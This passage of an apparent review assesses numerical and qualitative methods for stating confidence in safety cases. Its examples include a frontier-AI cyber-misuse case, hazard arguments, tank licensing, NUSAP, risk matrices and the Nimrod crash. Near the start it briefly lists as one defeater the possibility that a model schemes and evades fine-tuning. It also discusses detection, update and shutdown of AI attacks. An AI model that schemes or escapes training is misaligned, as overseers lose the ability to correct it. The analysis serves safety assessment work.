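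The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse template. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument might be wrong. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that evaluators under pressure may bias their tasks. It gave the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning, only 19%. When Barrett and colleagues ran the process ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

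They regard this consistency as an advantage over human panels, whose answers vary widely. But 50 copies of one model share the same training data and probably many of the same errors, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. The seven similar estimates also differ from each other by little more than a single estimate varies between runs, so they are a poor guide to which objection is most serious. Barrett and colleagues think a mixed panel of people and models would do better.

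### Monitoring for attacks that nobody can describe

The safety case's claim that monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day is open to serious doubt, and that doubt is especially hard to put a number on. A developer cannot test whether its system is capable of a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for such attacks after deployment. But attackers try to avoid detection, and some security flaws have gone unnoticed for long periods while attackers used them.

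Assurance 2.0 allows developers to accept a doubt they cannot remove, called a residual doubt, if they assess the risk it leaves. They then have to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it could do. But they chose monitoring because they could not describe such attacks, and the risk assessment requires a description. In Stirling's terms, they would be treating ignorance as risk. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other harms from frontier AI. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning an argument that society or the affected systems could withstand an unforeseen kind of attack. Such an argument would still need some limit on how bad the attack could be.

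### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer methods

A Bayesian network can represent doubts that depend on each other. Each node in the diagram is an uncertain quantity, and arrows run to it from the quantities it depends on. The assessor states how probable each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it, and software calculates the remaining probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby use software testing as an example. Engineers write both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right, from the same specification. An error in the specification can therefore lead to both a wrong program and an oracle that passes it. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the specification is 99% likely to be correct. If it is, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle 95%. If it isn't, these chances fall to 50% and 2%.

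In this network, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time. Good's ratio is only about 3, so the tests are weak evidence. The probability that the program is correct after a pass is still 99.5%, mainly because the assumptions already imply 98.5% before any test. If the engineers first check that the specification is easy to test against, the chance that an incorrect program passes falls from 33% to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that these input figures were "plucked from the air", and they value the network mainly for "what if" questions, such as how much that check helps.

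Dempster-Shafer theory instead addresses the problem that an assessor may have little evidence either way. It lets her divide her belief between "true", "false" and "don't know". For instance, she might judge a mathematical proof 80% sufficient to support a claim and 10% insufficient, and leave the other 10% uncommitted. A rule then combines such judgements from several sources. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the original rule, and methods for safety cases use several of them. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory can help weigh evidence but is poorly suited to the logical steps higher in the argument.

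### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. The inventors had mostly supported their techniques with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and then changed a few details, keeping the original weights and formulas so nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique.

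Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three, because two of the papers contained no example they could reproduce and the example in the third was unsuitable for variation.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), which averages the support for each hazard with equal weights. In a hypothetical system with 21 hazards, engineers have proved that they eliminated 20, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. Fault analysis and tests support the claim about the last hazard, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The method gives the whole argument a sufficiency of 0.801.

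Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the software that checked one of the proofs. The proof is then almost worthless, and its sufficiency falls to 0.05. The average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

One hazard has almost no support, but the result has hardly changed. In another variant, all the proofs are sound, but operating experience shows that the last hazard occurs far more often than the safety case allows. The sufficiency of the whole argument is still 0.777.

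Graydon and Holloway then regrouped the hazards. They kept the worthless proof but treated the 19 well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the sufficiency drops from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the argument changes from acceptable to unacceptable. The figure of 0.079 seems to be an arithmetical slip, because it divides by 21 when only three hazards remain. The method's own formula gives

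(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is large when the evidence has stayed the same. However, the verdict probably does not change. Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency, and the corrected uncertainty here is only about 0.075. By that test, this argument remains acceptable even though one of its three hazards has almost no support, which makes the averaging look worse.

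In another counterexample, the calculated confidence barely changes in response to a doubt that should be decisive. Xingyu Zhao, Dajian Zhang and colleagues (2012) used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated two hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
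|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the list omits a hazard would still be 86% confident in the system's safety. The three results lie on a straight line, so doubt about the list, however strong, can lower that confidence by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Multiplication can produce the opposite error. Cyra and Górski's method multiplies beliefs for some kinds of step. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 20 hazards. An assessor was certain that engineers had dealt with four of the hazards, had very high confidence for 13 and had high confidence for three. The result was very low confidence in safety. The method gave the same rating to a system where the assessor was certain about 19 hazards but had almost no support for the claim that engineers had dealt with the other one, although the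 two systems need different treatment.

### The charge of false precision

The figure of 89.996% has five digits, but it is calculated from guesses that experts could hardly make to the nearest 5%. Graydon and Holloway warn that this apparent precision may lead readers to trust such results too much. They argue that a numerical method that works no better than a verbal one may therefore be riskier. They also reject the defence that calculation is at least systematic, because a systematic method can still be wrong.

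Rounding to 90% would remove the unjustified digits but not the main fault, which is that the hazard list has almost no effect on the result. A reader who sees only the result cannot notice this. Graydon and Holloway could find the fault because the method was explicit enough for them to repeat with different inputs. If an assessor had written "high confidence", nobody could have checked how much she relied on the list. The numbers are much more useful to someone who can vary them than to an executive who sees only the final one.

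Reporting a range also helps. For the reactor, the assessor's judgements support only a range of 80% to 90%, although 81% would look more impressive.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for different steps

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method that tries to avoid these problems. They had previously used the product rule and the sum of doubts throughout an argument, but they no longer recommend this because both rules give very low figures for the top claim and take little account of how the argument works. In the new method, the assessor first identifies why a step has several subclaims, then chooses a rule to match.

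When a step has only one subclaim, the assessor multiplies her confidence in the subclaim, in the inference from it and in the side-claim. If these are 80%, 95% and 90%, the result is 68.4%.

**Diverse subclaims** support the same conclusion in different ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but might do so after a fault. Testing gives them 95% confidence, and static analysis, in which software examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the conclusion is in doubt only where both leave a doubt:

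doubt = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence is therefore 99.5%. The engineers are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and multiplying the two figures gives about 89.5%.

This last step is odd because the engineers have added a second method, yet admitting some doubt about its independence leaves them less confident than the 95% they had from testing alone. The multiplication treats the conclusion as false whenever the side-claim is false. In that case, though, the engineers lose only the benefit of combining the methods and still have the test results. The product is therefore a safe lower limit on their confidence but a misleading estimate of it.

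Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assuming independence leaves more room for error when confidence in the subclaims is low. With 49% confidence in each of two subclaims, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%. The correct figure is 49% if both subclaims remove exactly the same concerns and 98% if they remove entirely different ones. This range is wider in percentage points than for well-supported subclaims, but a safety decision may depend on the size of the remaining doubt. In the example of testing and static analysis, complete overlap would leave ten times as much doubt, 5% rather than 0.5%. Overlap is likely when both methods use the same specification, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard demands.

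**Partitioned subclaims** each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. The method takes an average, weighted by how much of the risk belongs to each part. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the result is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

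A side-claim that the three parts are separate and complete, with 99% confidence, reduces this to 89.6%.

Whether to use an average depends on how the claim is worded. If the weights are the chances that a dangerous event is of each kind, the average gives the chance that the system copes with one such event. A claim that the system copes with every kind of event over years of service needs all three subclaims to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68%. An assessor who uses the average for this stronger claim will be far too confident.

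**Contained subclaims** overlap completely, because one removes only concerns that another has already removed. The weaker subclaim adds no confidence, so the method uses the higher of the two confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby see little reason to build such an argument deliberately, but the rule gives a cautious figure for diverse subclaims when nobody can justify assuming they are independent.

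**Cumulative subclaims** build on each other, as in the AI example, where the developer can respond to an attack only after detecting it. The assessor multiplies her confidence in detection by her confidence in the update given detection, and then by her confidence in the shutdown given both. Bloomfield and Rushby think that Barrett and colleagues' estimates already have this conditional form. If so, the product of 22% is exact without assuming independence.

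Assessors can also use the product to compare possible improvements. Removing all doubt about detection would raise overall confidence from 22% to 45%, while doing the same for the shutdown would raise it to 39%, and for the update to 27%. In a simple chain, however, the best part to improve is always the one with the lowest confidence, which assessors can find without multiplying.

They also apply the different rules to a single step with three subclaims, in which the assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

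| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Cumulative, with 89% and 95% for the later subclaims once the earlier ones hold | Multiply the conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Contained | Take the highest | 90% |
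| Diverse and independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. How the assessor classifies the step matters far more here than whether they assign 85% or 90% to one of the subclaims. That classification is a qualitative judgement about how the argument works, and the final percentage does not show it.

### Whether checking the logic first is enough

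Bloomfield and Rushby claim that their method is immune to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Their main reason is that in Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic before they calculate confidence, which means they must first answer the defeaters and judge every claim in the argument to be true. If the proof for one of 21 hazards were worthless, they would reject the claim about that hazard and stop until someone repaired the argument, so the average could not hide the gap.

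A better formula solves most of the problem with the incomplete hazard list. The method multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, the result is 89.9% when the assessor is 99.9% confident in the side-claim, 76.5% when she is 85% confident, and 0.09% when she is 0.1% confident. Even without the logical check, the result falls as doubt about the list grows, as it should.

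The worthless proof is different, because only the logical check stops the average from hiding it. The check therefore has to be reliable, and the assessor must either accept or reject each claim. Suppose she is 95% confident in the claims about 20 hazards and 60% confident in the claim about a 21st. If she rejects that claim, the work stops. If she accepts it as true, the average with equal weights is 93.3%, compared with 95% if all the claims were equally strong. The most important decision is then whether 60% is enough to accept a claim, and the method provides no threshold for this. A strict threshold would help, but if it were 90%, for example, a claim at 89% might stop the work while one at 91% would pass and be hidden by the average.

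Bloomfield and Rushby partly answer this. They expect the numbers to draw attention to claims that assessors accepted with less certainty. This works if somebody reads the figures for the individual claims, and a list of the five weakest would probably be more useful than the total. The numbers don't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. If the assessor doesn't know that the proof had the wrong premises, she will accept it as true and give it a high probability.

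Bloomfield and Rushby also dismiss the objection that regrouping subclaims can change the average. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each with 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Their own weights are a better answer, because if the stronger subclaim had half the weight, each of its ten pieces should have a twentieth, and the average would stay at 72.5%. But setting the weights requires estimating how much of the total risk each hazard contributes, which may be as hard as assessing the system's safety.

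### Three tests for any method

Graydon and Holloway base their objection partly on counterexamples and partly on their belief that whoever proposes a method has to show that it works. They suggest three kinds of evidence. People who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should also produce similar results. Across many systems, those with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

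Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, not with a trial in which several assessors use it independently. The arithmetic is repeatable, but the inputs may not be. Cyra and Górski tested their older method by having 31 master's students assess simple arguments. When a student judged the same conclusion twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a step on a verbal scale. Assessors using Bloomfield and Rushby's method would also have to agree on whether subclaims are diverse, partitioned, contained or cumulative. Graydon and Holloway observe that repeatability is only a minimum requirement, since a method that always reported "medium confidence" would meet it. This also limits what we can conclude from the consistent answers of Barrett and colleagues' panel.

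The method's score is likely to depend on how a team lays out its argument. Suppose two teams write safety cases for the same shutdown system, and both rely on the same ten conditions. One team states the conditions and is 99% confident in each, so multiplying by these side-claims reduces its confidence by almost a tenth. The other team doesn't mention them, and its score stays higher. A careful assessor should notice the omission during the logical check, but if she doesn't, the less candid team gets the better score. This would be especially harmful if a regulator set a minimum score, because every team would then have a reason to write down fewer conditions.

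Predictive power is the hardest to test, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. A more practical test would check assessors' calibration on claims lower in the argument, many of which turn out true or false within months. Developers could test the combination rules in the same way. In the AI example, they could run repeated drills with simulated attacks, record how often each of the three stages finishes on time, and compare the calculated chance of meeting the seven-day limit with the share of drills that meet it. A close match would justify some trust in that part of the calculation, although a drill can include only the kinds of attack its designers imagined.

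## The qualitative information that a risk figure needs

Two systems can have the same calculated risk and still require different decisions. Suppose a company wants to install two tanks for a toxic liquid, and its engineers estimate that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious leak per year. The regulator's limit is 1 in 20,000 per year, so both tanks seem to pass easily.

Tank A is a standard design. Owners of such tanks have reported 20 serious leaks in two million tank-years, which directly gives a figure of 1 in 100,000 a year. Tank B is a new design with an inner and an outer wall, and nobody has operated one yet. The engineers got the same figure by multiplying three estimates: a 1 in 100 chance each year that the inner wall cracks, a 1 in 100 chance that the outer wall then leaks too, and a 1 in 10 chance that the alarm fails to bring help in time.

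| What the regulator needs to know | Tank A | Tank B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Serious leaks from any cause, in tanks that owners inspect every two years | Serious leaks that begin with a crack in the inner wall |
| Data | 20 leaks in two million tank-years | Three engineers' opinions and a year of laboratory tests on steel samples |
| Model | A count | A product of three probabilities |
| Main assumption | The company will maintain this tank as well as other owners maintain theirs | A crack in one wall does not make a leak in the other more likely |
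| Left out | Causes too new or too rare to appear in the records | Overfilling, collisions and earthquakes |
| If the main assumption is wrong | Three times as many leaks would mean 1 in 33,000 | An outer wall that leaks half the time would mean 1 in 2,000 |

Tank A would have to leak five times as often as similar tanks to exceed the limit. Tank B would exceed it if the outer wall leaked in more than 1 in 20 of the cases where the inner wall cracks. That could easily happen, because both walls are made of the same steel and corrode in the same air. The regulator can reasonably license Tank A now and ask for corrosion tests on Tank B's outer wall before licensing Tank B. Tank B may be safer, but the company doesn't yet have the evidence to show it.

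The threshold of 1 in 20 is probably the most useful item in Tank B's record, because it replaces a general worry about the model with a question that engineers can test.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study, a famous risk calculation, ran into trouble because its readers received the figures without enough of this information. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study, which examined how likely serious accidents were at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the project and published the study in 1975.

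Rasmussen's team examined two plants in detail. They drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. They then used fault trees to work out how each system could fail through its pumps, valves and operators. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gave the probability of that accident sequence. The probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core added up to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

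Most readers saw only the executive summary, whose charts compared nuclear accidents with air crashes, dam failures and meteorites. A note gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five either way.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The group blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a common cause. It also found the calculations very hard to trace and considered the executive summary a poor description of the report. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

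Common causes alone can produce an error much larger than a factor of five. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands could fail together anywhere from once in a million demands to once in 1,000, depending on how far they share causes of failure. Where the study lacked better information, it used the geometric mean of two such extremes, about 1 in 32,000 in this case. But without information about the causes the pumps share, there is no reason to think this figure is more accurate than either extreme.

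Lewis's group nevertheless wanted regulators to use the method more. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The study showed that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk. The group complained that research priorities had hardly changed in response. Six months later, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a slow loss of coolant through a stuck-open valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

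A single accident cannot confirm a probability, but this one supported the study's ranking of dangers. A ranking can be right even if the total is wrong, because an error that affects every accident sequence equally doesn't change their order. The study's critics and supporters both had a point, since its figures were much less certain than the summary implied, but calculating them had exposed a danger that earlier engineering judgement had underrated.

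### Grading a number with NUSAP

Adding warnings to a risk figure is difficult. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) describes an adviser who has to report a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident. Lay readers will find her report tedious and incomprehensible if she explains every uncertainty in prose, but critics can accuse her of claiming more certainty than she has if she leaves the uncertainties out.

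Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a notation for such cases called NUSAP. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the range around the number. Assessment is a short judgement of the number's reliability, such as "optimistic", and pedigree is a record of how the number was produced.

Costanza and his co-authors use the example of a marksman with faulty sights to explain why spread is not enough. His shots may land close together but far from the bullseye. Anyone can measure how tightly the shots cluster, but in science nobody can see the target, so experts have to judge accuracy from the way the measurement was made. For Tank B, the three engineers might all put the chance of an outer leak between 1 in 80 and 1 in 120 because each had overlooked corrosion.

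A pedigree matrix makes these judgements more uniform. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives one for pollution data in its guide to the method. Experts score each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Score of 4 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An exact measure of the quantity | Well correlated, but measures something else | No clear relation |
| Empirical basis | Controlled experiments and many direct measurements | Modelled data or indirect measurements | Crude speculation |
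| Method | Best practice in an established field | Acceptable, with limited agreement on its reliability | No discernible rigour |
| Validation | Checked against independent measurements over a long period | Checked against measurements that are not independent | None |

Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues used this approach in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* on the Dutch estimate of solvent vapours from paint. The figure for 1998 was 52,000 tonnes, and 95% of the calculated distribution lay within 15% of it. They divided each input's total score by the maximum to get a "strength" between 0 and 1, then plotted strength against the input's contribution to the overall uncertainty. The solvent content of imported paint had the worst combination, because it strongly affected the result but was an assumption with a strength of only 0.3. The volume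 of imported paint had a strength of 0.8.

A reader who saw only "plus or minus 15%" would not know this. The range came from the experts' own estimates of each input's uncertainty, so an error they had not recognised about imported paint could put the true figure outside it. A government can also use the plot to decide where to spend its research money, because a weak input that hardly affects the result is less urgent to improve.

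Because the strength score is an average, it can hide a zero, just as an average of confidences can hide a worthless proof. The national sales figures for one type of paint scored 3, 3.5 and 4 on the first three criteria and 0 for validation, because nobody had checked them against anything independent. Their strength was still about 0.7. The four separate scores are more informative than their average. The interviews that produced the scores may have been even more valuable, since they uncovered five disputable assumptions, 15 sources of error and four possible sources of motivational bias.

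### Strength of knowledge

Roger Flage and Terje Aven, two Norwegian risk researchers, proposed a simpler rating in 2009. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, restate their four conditions for calling the knowledge behind a risk assessment strong:

- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- Experts broadly agree.
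- Enough reliable data are available.
- People understand the phenomena well, and the models are known to predict them well.

In Flage and Aven's scheme, knowledge is strong only if all four conditions hold. It is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree or the phenomena are poorly understood. Cases in between are rated medium. Tank A's figure rests on strong knowledge if the company maintains its tanks as others do. Tank B's rests on weak knowledge, because nobody has data on how its two walls fail together. The regulator could then read "1 in 100,000, strong knowledge" beside "1 in 100,000, weak knowledge" and know to question Tank B's figure.

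Hafver and his co-authors apply this idea to a whole safety argument. They treat a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise as uncertain. Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. In tests, it found cracks about as often as experts did in the same photographs, and the authors treat the knowledge behind that result as strong. But the top claim the company wants to make is that the tool is as good as an expert who inspects the structure in person, and experts might see cracks on site that don't show up in photographs. The top claim remains uncertain until someone resolves that doubt, however many photographs the tool examines.

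This rule prevents good test results from hiding a missing step, but it also gives the same result for one minor doubt as for ten serious ones. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with uncertainties remaining, so any uncertainty is a reason to keep working. Regulators often have to decide before the work is finished, though, so they need to know which doubts could change the decision.

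The method does allow a developer to treat a poorly supported claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. For example, the owner of Tank B could measure the outer wall's thickness every month. Hafver and his co-authors have not yet tested their method on real cases.

### The climate panel's two scales

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one scale for how probable a result is and another for how well supported the finding is. The panel followed guidance from 2010 in the assessment it completed in 2023. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far experts agree.

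The guidance warns readers not to interpret "confidence" as a probability, but Bloomfield and Rushby use the word to mean a probability. Someone who reads both a climate report and a safety case therefore has to check which meaning applies.

The panel's 2021 report on sea level shows why the separation is useful. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, the likely rise by 2100 is between 0.63 and 1.01 metres, with medium confidence. The report adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not understand some ice-sheet processes well enough. With a single range, the panel would have had to either leave out the 2 metres or give it a probability that nobody could defend.

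An engineer who designs a sea wall still has to choose a height. The guidance has no formula for turning "likely, medium confidence" into odds, and such a formula would combine the likelihood and confidence ratings that the guidance keeps separate. She could design the wall for a 1-metre rise in sea level, with foundations strong enough for a later extension. If she cannot postpone part of the decision this way, she can learn from the two scales that the evidence is incomplete, but not how much to spend because of it.

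### A separate argument for confidence

A grade condenses the reasons for trusting a figure, but a safety case can give them in full. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) observe that safety case writers often mix these reasons with the argument about the system. The resulting documents are long and rambling, and both writers and reviewers can overlook weaknesses in them.

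They propose two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. The confidence argument explains why a sceptical reader should accept each step, piece of background information and piece of evidence in the safety argument. For each one, it has to give grounds for belief, identify gaps in knowledge and show that the remaining gaps are acceptable.

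Their example is an insulin pump for people with diabetes. The safety argument covers hazards such as too much insulin, too little insulin and electric shock. One step divides the risk of excess insulin into doses that the patient commanded and doses that she did not. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so a hacker could command a dose, and the definitions may not make clear which group that dose belongs to. Reviewers can find and settle this question in the confidence argument, which keeps it out of the account of how the pump works.

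When developers find a gap, they can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of argument or collect more evidence. Hawkins and colleagues ask them to match the effort to the risk by considering how likely the missing evidence is to be unfavourable and how much that would damage the rest of the argument.

Readers can also question the claims in the confidence argument, so its writers need to decide where to stop. The one in the pump example even covers the possibility that a word processor corrupted the design document. Hawkins and his co-authors accept that people writing large safety cases will have to concentrate on the most important steps. Their only support for the proposal was their own early experience, which they describe as encouraging.

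### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The authors of a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence. Eliminative argumentation tries to correct this by making them list reasons why a claim could be wrong and then remove those reasons one by one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, divide these reasons, or defeaters, into three kinds. For the claim that a reactor's shutdown system works because it passed its tests, they might be:

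- **Rebutting**: the system failed last month. This contradicts the claim.
- **Undermining**: the engineers tested an old version of the program. This attacks the evidence.
- **Undercutting**: the simulated emergencies do not resemble real ones. This attacks the step from the evidence to the claim.

An undercutting defeater means that the tests give no reason to think the system is safe, though it does not show that the system is unsafe. A reader can easily miss this lack of support when every test result is good.

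Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting how many reasons for doubt have been removed. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so gross that it appears whenever the block runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks, so it removes three of the four reasons for doubt. They write this as 3/4 but insist that it does not mean 75%. They also do not allow 2/4 to be shortened to 1/2, because that would hide how many doubts remain.

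The count of answered objections is a fair record of work done but a poor basis for comparing systems. An assessor who thinks of one objection and answers it scores 1/1. A colleague who thinks of 20 and answers 19 scores 19/20, although he probably understands the system far better. The count also gives a trivial objection the same weight as a missing hazard.

In Assurance 2.0, assessors use defeaters mainly to control which parts of an argument people may rely on. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even if she can say only that something seems to be missing. Until someone investigates the defeater, that part and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

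If the objection proves correct, the developers have to change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt. If it proves wrong, they can keep the objection and the answer on file for the next reviewer who has the same worry. A decision-maker who receives the list of accepted flaws with the risk figure can see which flaws the developers knew about and chose to tolerate.

### What 19 practitioners said

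Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had compared a case with a checklist, often one based on an industry standard. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

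Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and one said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Some doubted that the methods worked or that anyone could choose the inputs reliably. Others expected difficulty explaining a result such as 86% to a regulator, or did not know whether 82% was enough to deploy a system. Several feared that managers would trust a figure simply because it was a figure.

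The work involved also discouraged people. Diemert and colleagues describe one Dempster-Shafer method that needs four inputs for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each higher claim. An industrial case with 500 claims would therefore need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

These opinions are better evidence about why people avoid numerical methods than about whether the methods work. None of the 13 critics reported having used a numerical method on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviewers also recruited through their own professional networks, so the interviewees may not represent the field.

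The participants also criticised qualitative methods. One thought that engineers relied too much on peer review. Others pointed out that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, and that two experts can reach different verdicts on the same argument. The best evidence for defeaters came from a participant whose organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of a product. When it added a search for defeaters to its established process, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but finding actual faults is a more convincing benefit than feeling more confident.

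### Risk matrices that reverse the order

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating risk. The matrix is a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. An assessor places each danger in a cell, and the cell's label determines the danger's priority. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that the method can rank dangers in the wrong order. In the simplest matrix, both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5.

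| | Loss below 0.5 | Loss above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Probability below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

A danger with probability 0.49 and loss 0.49 is rated low, although its expected loss is 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. A danger with probability 0.51 and loss 0.10 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.051. A manager who follows the labels will deal first with the second danger, whose expected loss is about a fifth of the first's.

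The error can affect a whole list of dangers. Frequent accidents tend to be minor, and severe ones tend to be rare. Suppose that, for each danger on a list, the probability and the loss add up to 0.75. Every danger in the medium cells then has a smaller expected loss (below 0.125) than every danger in the low cell (between 0.125 and 0.141), so the manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the ratings.

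More cells make the errors smaller but do not remove them, because dangers just on either side of a boundary still get different labels. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of dangers, perhaps fewer than 10%. A matrix can still separate a probable disaster from an unlikely inconvenience, but most people can do that without one. An assessor who knows enough to say that a probability is just below 0.5 should write down the probability. Ratings of knowledge as weak, medium or strong also have boundaries, so they are safer beside a figure than in place of it.

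### The Nimrod safety case

A detailed written argument can fail as badly as a matrix. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. The people responsible for it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the task as complete, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% were unclassified. Neither the defence ministry's project team nor its independent adviser corrected this.

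The safety case had considered a fire in the compartment where Haddon-Cave concluded that this one had probably started. Fuel could leak there and reach a very hot pipe, but the safety case wrongly rated the danger as improbable.

The methods in this section would have given reviewers several chances to question that rating. A pedigree score would have shown how weak its basis was, and reviewers could have raised the obvious defeater that old aircraft leak fuel. But authors who are sure of their conclusion can give themselves high scores and dismiss objections. Haddon-Cave wanted to change attitudes as well as paperwork, so he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and asked for short, readable documents written by people who know the equipment.

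A count of the fuel leaks in the maintenance records would have helped here too. Nimrods leaked regularly, so the count would have given good reason to reject the word "improbable".

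## Whether a probabilistic safety target can cover epistemic risk

Many regulators decide whether a risk is low enough by comparing the risk figure with a probabilistic safety target, a numerical limit on the frequency or probability of a given harm. An example is the limit of 1 in 20,000 a year for serious leaks from the tank discussed earlier. Such targets suit failures that engineers can count, such as stuck valves. They are harder to apply to epistemic risk, the danger that arises if the safety argument, its model or its assumptions are wrong. Some researchers want to include this danger in the risk figure, while others want to control it with separate rules.

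### One in a billion per flight hour

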